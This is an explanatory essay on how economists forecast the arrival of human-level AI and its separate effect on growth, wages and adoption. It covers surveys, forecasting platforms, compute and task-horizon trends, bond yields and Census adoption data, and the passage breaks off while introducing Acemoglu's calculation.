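# When human-level AI arrives and what it does to the economy: separating the two in economic forecasts

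## When human-level AI arrives and what follows: two separate questions

Forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect the economy combine a claim about technology with a claim about economics. The technological claim is about when machines will reach some level of ability, often human-level AI, meaning AI that can do all, or nearly all, the work people do at least as well as they do it. The economic claim is about what happens to output, wages and inequality after that. A published figure such as "3 per cent growth by 2030" usually depends on both claims, and readers cannot tell from the figure alone how much of it comes from each.

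Take two forecasters. Forecaster A gives human-level AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2030, and expects the economy to grow by 3 per cent a year if it does. Forecaster B gives it a 5 per cent chance and expects growth of 12 per cent. Both expect 2 per cent if it does not arrive. Their averages are:

A: 0.50 × 3% + 0.50 × 2% = 2.5%

B: 0.05 × 12% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.5%

A and B publish the same forecast for opposite reasons. A thinks human-level AI is as likely as not to arrive but would add little to growth, while B thinks it is unlikely to arrive but would raise growth enormously. Their forecasts therefore respond differently to news. If the technology arrives, A's forecast rises from 2.5 to 3 per cent and B's rises from 2.5 to 12. If impressive new systems persuade both to add ten percentage points to the chance of arrival, A's forecast rises to 2.6 per cent and B's to 3.5. The starting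 figure of 2.5 per cent is realistic. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports it as the median forecast for US growth up to 2030 among economists, AI experts and practised forecasters alike.

The same sum works for any number of capability levels. Write c for the level AI has reached by a given date and Y for the outcome of interest, say growth in that year. Then

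E[Y] = Σ P(c) × E[Y | c]

The expected outcome is the probability of each capability level times the outcome expected at that level, summed over all levels. The left-hand side is an unconditional, all-things-considered forecast. Each term E[Y | c] is a conditional forecast, which assumes that AI has reached level c.

The formula works for averages, but surveys mostly collect medians, which do not add up this way. Almost all of B's probability is near 2 per cent, so B's median forecast is about 2 per cent, and a survey that asked only for medians would miss the 12 per cent. The formula's two parts also depend on each other. If human-level AI arrives in 2028, the economy will have fewer data centres and robots than it would in 2045, so the effects may differ. A careful conditional forecast therefore has to state the date as well as the level of AI.

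Between arrival and outcome there is a further step. A capability changes nothing in the national accounts until firms use it, and adoption, the spread of an existing capability through firms and jobs, takes time. With a for the extent of adoption, the formula becomes

E[Y] = Σ P(c) × [ Σ P(a | c) × E[Y | c, a] ]

where the inner sum runs over the possible extents of adoption. This can change what A and B are disagreeing about. Suppose A agrees with B that human-level AI in wide use would bring 12 per cent growth, but gives only a 10 per cent chance that firms will have adopted it widely by 2030, and expects 2 per cent growth until they do. A's conditional forecast is then 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 2% = 3%, exactly the figure A began with. What looked like scepticism about the power of the technology was a view about delay, and for 2045 A might well forecast the same growth as B.

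Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, divide the process into the same three stages: a system with the capability exists, firms put it into widely used products and workflows, and productivity or labour markets measurably change. Computer scientists usually forecast the first stage and economists the last, so a computer scientist who predicts human-level machines by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on work before 2045 can both be right. The length of the gaps between stages is uncertain. Sarma and colleagues note that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after the sector first adopted electricity. The chatbot ChatGPT, by contrast, had 100 million users within two months. Opening an account is a much smaller step than reorganising a factory, so this rapid uptake doesn't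 rule out a long delay before productivity rises, although software does spread without new wiring.

Some economists set the date aside. The organisers of a Stanford conference in September 2025 told contributors to assume that a very powerful AI exists and to work out what it would mean for their own field, as Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek recall in their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*. The results are conditional forecasts, not predictions for a particular year. Economists first asked the second question about machinery two centuries ago. David Ricardo, and later Karl Marx, had no date to guess because the machines were already in use.

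### What counts as arrival

P(c) can't be estimated until c is defined, and small changes in wording have shifted forecasts by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while others estimated when machines would be able to do so for every occupation. The combined forecasts reached a 50 per cent chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

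That gap is hard to justify logically. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the difference. It may be purely an effect of framing, or it may come from the order of the questions, since the occupations group had first thought about particular jobs such as truck driver and surgeon. Some respondents may also have ignored the instruction and estimated when employers would actually have replaced everyone. Sarma and colleagues make a similar mistake when they describe the later date as requiring economic deployment, which the question excluded. The choice of wording matters a great deal for forecasts of the economy in 2050, because human-level AI will probably have arrived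 by then under one wording but probably not under the other.

Definitions of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) also vary. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, use the term for AI that performs all cognitive tasks at least as well as a skilled human. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, use it for AI that can perform all tasks that humans can perform, including physical ones. AI that could not do a plumber's physical work could therefore be AGI under the first definition but not the second. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) cites evidence that existing models already meet a looser definition, which requires AI to match or surpass people across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

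All of these describe what machines can do, but "transformative AI" was originally defined by its consequences. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, coined the term for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to mean AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Such AI need not be human-level, since a system that could only do science, but did it extremely well, might be enough. Karnofsky also gave a more detailed definition that is partly about capability. One way for AI to meet it is to do, at about the cost of a human worker, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016.

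That definition needs a fixed year because the tasks people do change over time. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024) observe in *The Economics of Transformative AI* that a threshold such as 80 per cent of human tasks moves with those changes, and that machines have probably already taken over more than 80 per cent of what people did in 1800. Nobody counts that mechanisation as human-level AI.

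Later writers defined the consequence numerically. Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, used "transformative AI" for AI that drives world output to grow by roughly 20 to 30 per cent a year, and put the chance of it at about 50 per cent by 2050. Her colleague Davidson (2021) argued in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that good evidence that the world economy will grow by about 3 per cent a year until 2100 would be evidence that transformative AI is not coming this century. That is correct on this definition, but only because the definition makes the economic outcome part of the event being dated. If machines could do every job by 2035 but growth rose only to 6 per cent, a forecaster using Cotra's definition would have to report that transformative AI had not arrived. The definition fixes E[Y | c] at growth of 20 per cent or more, so all the economics moves into P(c),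 where it is much harder to see. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, however, defines the same term purely by capability, as AI able to do every economically valuable task better than humans, which would automate all labour "if implemented".

Specialists also confuse the two questions. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, define explosive growth as annual world output above 130 per cent of its highest previous level, so a rebound after a crash does not count. They put the odds of widespread automation and subsequent explosive growth by the end of the century at about even. As written, that is the probability that both happen. Trammell and Korinek, however, report it as a 50 per cent chance of a tenfold rise in the growth rate *if* AGI is developed this century, and Karger and colleagues also give it as a conditional probability. The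 two readings agree only if arrival is certain. If the chance of arrival were 80 per cent, a 50 per cent chance of both events would imply about a 63 per cent chance of explosive growth given arrival, while a 50 per cent chance given arrival would imply only a 40 per cent chance of both. It is safer to define "human-level AI" by what machines can do and to argue separately for its effect on growth.

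### The economics behind the second question

Most models that supply E[Y | c] are task models, in which output is made from many tasks, each done by either workers or machines. Korinek and Suh, for example, rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines can do increasingly complex ones over time. Suppose a translation bureau has ten translators who spend half their time drafting translations and half checking them. If software takes over the drafting at almost no cost, the translators can spend all their time checking, and the bureau can produce twice as many pages. All ten keep their jobs if customers want twice as many pages at the new price; otherwise, some will lose them. Once software can also do the checking, no task is left that needs a translator. Full automation is the point at which this is true of all work in the economy.

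In the bureau, checking limited output once drafting was cheap. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input or task can replace another. If a 1 per cent fall in one input's relative price leads buyers to use 2 per cent more of it relative to the other, the elasticity is 2. Trammell and Korinek illustrate the extreme case of zero elasticity with left and right shoes, because nobody buys more left shoes than right ones, however cheap the left ones become. A shortage of either input limits output when the elasticity is below one, while plenty of one input can make up for a lack of the other when it is above one.

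The consequences are easiest to see in numbers. A simplified version of the formula Trammell and Korinek use makes output Y from capital K (machines, buildings, computers) and labour L:

Y = (K^ρ + L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with elasticity of substitution 1/(1 − ρ)

Hold labour at 1, raise capital from 1 to 100, and let competition set the wage equal to the extra output that a little more labour would add. For an elasticity of 0.5 (ρ = −1) and one of 2 (ρ = 0.5), the results are:

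| Capital rises from 1 to 100 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.50 → 0.99 | 4 → 121 |
| Wage | 0.25 → 0.98 | 2 → 11 |
| Labour share | 50% → 99% | 50% → 9% |

With the low elasticity, a hundred times as much capital does not quite double output, because workers are the scarce input, and they receive nearly all the income. With the high elasticity, output rises thirtyfold and most of the income goes to the owners of capital. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates below one for capital and labour as a whole, so output and the split of income depend heavily on whether AI would raise the elasticity above one.

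The right-hand column also shows the difference between the labour share, which is the fraction of national income paid to workers, and the wage level, which is what a worker can buy. Discussions of AI and inequality often confuse the two. In that column, the labour share falls from a half to an eleventh while the wage goes up five and a half times. A forecast that "labour loses" therefore needs to specify which of the two would fall. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a limiting case in which total wages are no lower than before AGI while labour's share of output tends to zero. The wage never falls in the table because the amount of capital is the only thing that changes. Task models also let machines take over tasks that workers used to do, and wages can then fall.

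Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Labour productivity, which the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) defines as output per hour worked, does not count capital as an input. Economists usually calculate TFP growth by subtracting the contributions of labour and capital from output growth. Suppose output grows by 3 per cent in a year in which hours worked grow by 1 per cent and capital by 3 per cent, and workers receive 60 per cent of income. Labour and capital then account for 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 percentage points of growth, and the other 1.2 points are TFP growth. A forecast of what AI adds to TFP therefore leaves out growth that comes just from building more data centres, so it should not be read as a forecast of what AI adds to output.

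Building the data centres is capital accumulation, the growth of the stock of machines, buildings and computers through saving and investment. Each year's saving adds to the stock, and a larger stock produces more output to save from. Without other changes, though, each addition to the stock raises output by less. Davidson gives the example of a workforce that keeps receiving machines until every worker has both hands full, after which another machine adds very little. The low-elasticity case in the table follows the same pattern. The first ninefold increase in capital lifts output from 0.5 to 0.9, and the next elevenfold increase adds only 0.09. Lasting growth in such an economy has to come from technology that makes each worker more productive. The limit exists because machines need people to run them, a need that human-level AI could, by definition, remove.

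## How forecasters date the arrival of human-level AI

Forecasters estimate P(c), the chance that AI reaches a given level by a given date, in four main ways. They survey experts, pool the predictions of practised forecasters, extrapolate trends in computing power or in the length of tasks AI can finish, or infer investors' expectations from asset prices. Sarma and colleagues reviewed most of these methods for the research organisation RAND in April 2026. They found that surveys, forecasting platforms and models based on computing power had all moved towards earlier dates, but that the field had almost no resolved forecasts to judge them by. Current forecasts range from 2027 to 2116, and much of that range comes from forecasters' different views of what must exist for AI to count as having arrived.

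### Surveys of experts

The largest survey of AI researchers is still the one Grace and colleagues ran in October 2023. It produced forecast dates of 2047 for AI that can do every task and 2116 for AI that can do every occupation. They wrote to people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 15 per cent of the 18,459 with working addresses replied. The question about tasks went to 1,714 people and the one about occupations to 774. Both questions excluded work for which being human is an advantage, such as jury service.

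Both dates come from an average of respondents' forecasts, not from a typical respondent's answer. Each person gave three points, such as the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of arrival. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average crossed 50 per cent. This procedure gives sceptics a lot of weight. If 40 per cent of respondents saw almost no chance of arrival within a century, the other 60 per cent would have to average 83 per cent before the combined figure reached 50. A moderately larger group of sceptics on one question can therefore move its date decades later.

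The survey had two earlier rounds. The first, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes, had 352 respondents from two conferences.

| Survey round | 50% chance: every task | 50% chance: every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

Both questions asked only about feasibility, so the gap between the answers does not measure how long firms would take to put capable machines to work. If some respondents answered about adoption anyway, the gap mixes guesses about adoption with guesses about capability, and nobody can separate the two. Different people answered the two questions, so the inconsistency is between groups and does not show that individual researchers contradicted themselves.

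Several differences between the questions could have contributed. Only the tasks group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so some of the others may have allowed for wars or bans. Grace and colleagues also suggest that people may picture physical work when thinking of occupations but not when thinking of tasks. Phrasing also affected the answers. Half of the respondents gave the year by which arrival would reach a given probability, while the other half gave the probability of arrival within a given number of years. For the tasks question, the definition was the same for both groups, but the 50 per cent point was 17 years away for the first and 34 for the second.

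The changes between rounds are another reason for caution. The tasks date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in a period that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which is a plausible response to news. The occupations date moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier, leaving it 20 years earlier than in 2016. It is hard to think of anything that happened before 2022 that should have delayed the automation of every job by a generation while barely changing the date for every task.

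In these rounds, the forecast wait for machines that can do every task shrank from 45 years to 38 and then to 24. That fits less well with the old criticism that forecasters tend to put human-level AI about the same distance away whenever they are asked. Sarma and colleagues cite research suggesting that this distance is 15 to 25 years.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports forecasts made in April and May 2026 by a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and policy researchers. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would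 agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The corresponding median year for superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, was 2047.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. If there is a 20 per cent chance that it does not, the overall chance reaches 50 per cent only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 per cent, because 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. That point lies about halfway between 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional date is roughly 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians. It is later than the date from the 2023 survey, even though the newer definition is easier to meet, since it leaves out physical work and allows AI to cost more than people, and the panel had seen two and a half more years of progress. The need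 for a majority of experts to agree may add some delay, and the respondents were different people, but a reader who treated both surveys as precise would have to conclude that human-level AI had moved further away.

### Forecasting platforms and the form of the question

Platforms such as Metaculus collect predictions from anyone, score people on past accuracy and publish a combined forecast. In February 2026, the combined forecast on Metaculus's main AGI question, which has nearly 2,000 responses, gave a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50 per cent chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. In 2020, the 50 per cent date was about 50 years away. Over the year to February 2026, however, both dates moved two years further into the future.

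Metaculus forecasts update quickly and have a good record on short-term questions. Their weakness is that someone must eventually be able to rule that the event has happened, so the AGI question has four concrete conditions. Sarma and colleagues argue that such conditions tend to produce earlier dates because they are narrower than what most people mean by AGI. On platforms that use real money, a distant question also ties up a bettor's capital for years, so few people trade on it and a wealthy participant can shift the price. Part of the gap between 2033 and 2050 exists because the forecasts are for different events, but no one has measured how much.

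Asking when AI will reach human level is of limited use to an economist who wants to know about 2030. The answer concerns a single threshold, and a median of 2050 does not show whether AI in 2030 will be a little better than today's or nearly able to do everything. The economist can instead ask forecasters what AI will be able to do by a given year. Their answers give a probability for each level of capability at that date, which is the P(c) in the sum Σ P(c) × E[Y | c]. If the date is near, researchers can also soon check the forecasts against what happened.

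Answers in this form are easy to misread. In *Introducing LEAP*, which launched the expert panel just described, respondents estimated what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that each scenario for AI progress best matched events. Their estimates were 23 per cent for "rapid" progress, in which AI outdoes any software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks, and 28 per cent for slow progress. The paper reported these shares as the chances of each scenario. Critics objected because someone who is 60 per cent sure of moderate progress might still expect 90 per cent of the panel to agree on it if it occurs. Karger and colleagues later used similar scenarios in their survey about the economy.

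Short-term forecasts that can now be checked have a mixed record. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that its survey's combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks but too low on AI companies' revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was mostly accurate on five tests related to AI research. These forecasters were unusually bullish, with a median of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) looked at a longer and more recent period, the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had also underestimated it, and the heads of AI companies had overestimated it only slightly.

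Superforecasters' underestimates of AI progress over the next 18 months weaken the case for preferring their dates for human-level AI because of their record in other fields. This does not prove that a date of 2050 is too late, since a forecaster who misjudges how fast benchmark scores will rise can still be right that the last few human abilities will take AI decades to match.

### Extrapolating computing power and task length

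Models based on computing power calculate a date rather than relying on opinion. In the best-known model, from 2020, Ajeya Cotra began with estimates of how much computation a human brain performs and how much it would take to train a machine to match it. She then projected how much computation developers could afford each year, given cheaper hardware, larger budgets and more efficient algorithms. The forecast date is the first year in which they can afford the computation that training requires. Her central estimate was about 2050. Sarma and colleagues cite later work that updates the trends and puts the date around 2030.

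Estimates of the brain's computation vary by factors of thousands or more, but the effect on the forecast date depends on how fast computing power grows. The computing power used to train leading models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. At fivefold growth, a 1,000-fold error in the estimate shifts the date by only about four years. If shortages of money or electricity slowed growth to 1.5-fold a year, the same error would shift it by about 17 years. A more serious problem is the assumption that a machine with the brain's computing power would have its abilities, which no trend in hardware can confirm. Later models assume that AI speeds up AI research, and some also assume that investment rises with AI's returns. Both assumptions bring the date forward.

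The other common extrapolation uses the length of the tasks that AI can finish. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on software tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI model, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people needed. The task length at which the model succeeds half the time is its "time horizon". If the horizon is now H and doubles every D months, it reaches a target H* after

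D × log₂(H* / H) months

From 2019 to 2025, the length of the tasks AI models could finish, measured by how long they take a person, doubled about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November 2026. Reporting the results in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) writes that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. A working year of 2,000 hours is 50 times as long as a 40-hour week, or 5.6 doublings. If that trend continued, models would be able to finish year-long tasks about 20 months after the update, in mid-2028.

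The data don't show which horizon amounts to human-level ability, so choosing a working year is a judgement, and forecasters change their minds about it. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast the arrival of the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he had cut the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. Since he assumes that the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months, perhaps a third of the whole revision. The revision therefore reflects a new judgement about the necessary horizon as well as new measurements. By August the same three forecasters, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, called it unclear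 whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to a straight line, so the finding casts more doubt on the early part of the trend than on the recent part. It cannot show what happens with tasks longer than those in the data.

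The earliest current dates rest on a different measurement, the speed of AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence from the company. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) summarises METR's central estimate as progress at about twice the historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times unsurprising, and perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration due to AI. Kokotajlo previously saw a 50 per cent chance that an AI researcher that a company would choose over the best human team working without AI would arrive before 2029. He and his co-authors now all think this is likely to happen in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

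Their simpler extrapolations put the automated researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and a fuller model gives early 2027. These estimates are only partly independent, because most of them start from the same few months of unusually fast progress, much of it at one company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the key input. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts much of METR's finding but denies that it supports the second forecast. Faster AI research shows that AI can help to automate AI research. An automated researcher's ability to learn law, management or medicine quickly depends partly on whether it can get data from those fields, which METR did not study. Learning other fields is the more important step for a forecast of the whole economy, and it has the least evidence behind it.

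### How the required reliability moves the date

A 50 per cent success rate is useful for comparing models, but few employers would accept it from a worker. Requiring a higher success rate makes the forecast dates later, and the fitted curve can be used to estimate how much later. Suppose a model has a horizon of 40 hours at 50 per cent success and 8 hours at 80 per cent (the 8-hour figure is only illustrative). If the curve has the usual S-shape (a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length), the model's horizon at 99 per cent success is about 12 minutes. The table gives the dates at which its successors would handle tasks a working year long, starting from November 2026.

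| Success rate required | Horizon now | One-year tasks, doubling every 3.6 months | One-year tasks, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | mid-2028 | early 2030 |
| 80% | 8 hours | spring 2029 | mid-2031 |
| 99% | 12 minutes | late 2030 | late 2034 |

Requiring a 99 per cent success rate instead of 50 per cent delays the forecast date by more than two years on the fast trend and more than four on the slow one. The least certain part of this estimate is the assumption that the curve keeps its shape at very high success rates. An AI that can check its own work might improve faster at that level than the curve implies, while rare and unfamiliar problems could make the last few per cent harder to reach.

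Expert forecasts have lagged behind progress even on the stricter measures. In spring 2026 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. When the survey opened, the longest 80 per cent horizon was 1.5 hours. By the time the survey closed three weeks later, METR had measured a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. If the longest 80 per cent horizon has also doubled every 3.6 months, it passed eight hours around October 2026.

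Software tasks with checkable answers, however, overstate how well AI does human work in general. Faisal reports that no model in METR's November update reached the threshold on tasks that require judgement. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, the research group where she works. None met the standard the group expects of its employees, not even the two models at the top of Epoch's own index of benchmarks.

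These results are compatible with week-long horizons, since a model may complete a long, well-specified program and still write a research note that an editor has to redo. A forecaster whose threshold is success on half of long software tasks can reasonably say that it is close or already met. Forecasters who follow Grace and colleagues, and require machines to be better and cheaper than workers at every task, have to wait for the weakest ability to catch up and have no trend line to predict when it will.

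### Inferring a date from interest rates

The remaining method infers investors' expectations from real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that these rates should rise if investors expect transformative AI. In October 2025, Cunningham noted in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* that the rates had not risen.

The reasoning begins with someone deciding whether to spend money now or lend it. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save for that time, since an extra pound will matter less to them then. They want to spend more today, so borrowers must offer a higher rate to persuade them to lend. People who expect a catastrophe also have little reason to save, because they may not be alive to spend the money. Riches and ruin therefore push the rate in the same direction. A standard approximation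 is

r = ρ + θg + m

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer, and m is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. With ρ at 1 per cent, θ at 1, growth of 2 per cent and no risk of catastrophe, the rate is 3 per cent. Growth of 14 per cent would raise it to 15 per cent.

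Leaving aside premiums for risk, the rate on a 30-year bond is roughly the average of the one-year rates that investors expect over the 30 years. If they expected explosive growth to begin in ten years, the 30-year rate should rise now. An analyst can compare the actual rate with the one the formula implies to infer whether investors expect such growth before the bond matures.

What the analyst cannot recover from the bond's price is the date. Compare an economy in which human-level AI arrives after 25 years and raises growth to 14 per cent with one in which it arrives after 10 years and raises growth to only 5 per cent:

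Late arrival, large effect: (25 × 3% + 5 × 15%) / 30 = 5%

Early arrival, mild effect: (10 × 3% + 20 × 6%) / 30 = 5%

The 30-year rate is the same in both cases. It is also the same if AI arrives after 10 years, leaves growth at 2 per cent and brings a 3 per cent yearly risk of extinction, because 1 + 2 + 3 is again 6.

Bonds of other lengths help a little, since a 20-year bond would pay 3 per cent in the first economy and 4.5 per cent in the second. But investors are unsure of the date, which makes the two cases harder to distinguish. Suppose they think there is a 25 per cent chance that AI will have arrived by year 15, with rates of 15 per cent if it has and 3 per cent if it hasn't. The rate they expect for that year is about 6 per cent, just as if they were certain of an early arrival with a mild effect. This is the same problem as with forecasters A and B, but with a price instead of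 a published forecast. Low rates are evidence against AI that is both soon and drastic, but much weaker evidence against AI that arrives soon and changes growth slowly.

The formula also treats everyone as a single saver whose consumption grows with the economy. A worker who expects machines to take her job has a reason to save more, and if enough people do so, the prospect of human-level AI could lower interest rates. Investors may also be wrong, and the forecasting platforms and panels that have looked further ahead have mostly predicted slower AI progress than occurred.

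Later evidence from bond markets does not point to a date either. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), examined US bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks, whereas growing expectations of either great wealth or catastrophe should raise them. In their model, the falls correspond to lower expected growth or to a smaller perceived chance of extreme outcomes, good or bad. Investors could have traded this way even if they had become more confident that human-level AI would arrive early, provided they had also become more confident that it would be an ordinary technology.

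## From a capability to its effect on output by 2030

A forecast of output in 2030 depends heavily on how quickly firms can adopt AI. If an automated AI researcher arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues now think likely, firms will have at most three years to put the results to use in time to affect output in 2030.

### How long earlier technologies took

Electricity is the usual example of a slow start. The economic historian Paul David reported in 1990 that electric motors provided less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, nearly two decades after the first commercial power stations opened. The share took roughly another 20 years to reach half. Early adopters replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts that carried power to each machine. This saved a little fuel. The larger gain came from giving every machine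 its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work instead of around the shaft. That often required a new building, and few owners would tear down a profitable factory.

Computers followed a similar course. The first commercial microprocessor went on sale in 1971, but US productivity growth picked up only in the mid-1990s. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, who studied 15 technologies in 166 countries, found in 2010 that countries had adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. That average includes poor countries and covers two centuries, and newer technologies have spread faster than older ones, so it is a weak guide to how quickly American firms will adopt software.

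AI is in some ways easier to adopt than the electric motor was. It runs on computers and phones that firms already own, a worker can start using it without asking anyone, and a capable system can do part of the work of fitting itself into a business. But firms still need to reorganize to get the full benefit. A law firm that only gives its staff a chatbot is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with a motor and kept its old layout. To get more from AI, the firm may have to change who checks the work, how it charges clients and how many trainees it hires. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told NPR in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that he expects AI to improve quickly but to enter the economy more slowly.

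### How much firms and workers use AI now

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. The share that had rose from 17.3 per cent in early November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in the survey that ended on 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The share was higher among firms with at least 250 employees, averaging 40.7 per cent over six surveys, according to Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*.

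Older figures from the same survey are not comparable because in November 2025 the Bureau stopped asking about AI used in "producing goods or services" and began asking about AI in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). If a chart joins the two series, the jump between them is partly due to the new wording.

Other surveys give much higher numbers, mostly because they count something else. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 per cent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that these firms employed 32 per cent of workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41 per cent of individuals were using generative AI for work in November 2025. The figures for workers are higher than those for firms partly because a firm with 10,000 employees counts only once in the firm survey, and partly because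 an employee may use a chatbot without the manager knowing.

The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) states that more than half of all businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. That appears to be based on data from the payments company Ramp, whose index stood at 55.9 per cent that month. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) points out that the index covers businesses in Ramp's transaction records, and that McKinsey's figure of nearly nine in ten comes from a survey in which over a third of respondents work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. The Census figures are the better starting point for a forecast of the whole US economy.

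None of these percentages measures how much work AI does. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 per cent of their firms used AI, the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

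The Census figures do allow a rough estimate of how fast AI is spreading. New technologies tend to spread along an S-shaped curve. On the simplest such curve, the logistic, the ratio of users to non-users grows at a constant rate. Among US firms that ratio rose from 0.21 to 0.33 in about ten and a half months, a rate of about 65 per cent a year. At that rate, half of firms would be using AI by the end of 2028.

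That date matters for a rule of thumb from Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs, which appears in Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), a compilation of 14 forecasts. They observed that past productivity booms began about 20 years after the breakthrough, when roughly half of businesses had adopted the technology. Counting 20 years from the launch of ChatGPT puts the boom in the early 2040s, while counting from when half of businesses adopt AI puts it around 2029. The 2029 date is probably too early, because a firm that used a chatbot once in the past two weeks has changed much less than a factory that has rewired its machines. But the 2040s date depends on AI spreading at the speed of electricity, and so far it is spreading faster.

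### Acemoglu's calculation

The best-known low estimate comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. He starts from Hulten's theorem (1978). By this theorem, when a task becomes slightly cheaper, TFP for the whole economy rises by the percentage saving multiplied by the task's share of the economy. If tasks that make up 5 per cent of the economy become 10 per cent cheaper, TFP rises by 0.5 per cent. Estimating the effect of AI then requires only the share of tasks it changes and the average saving on those tasks.

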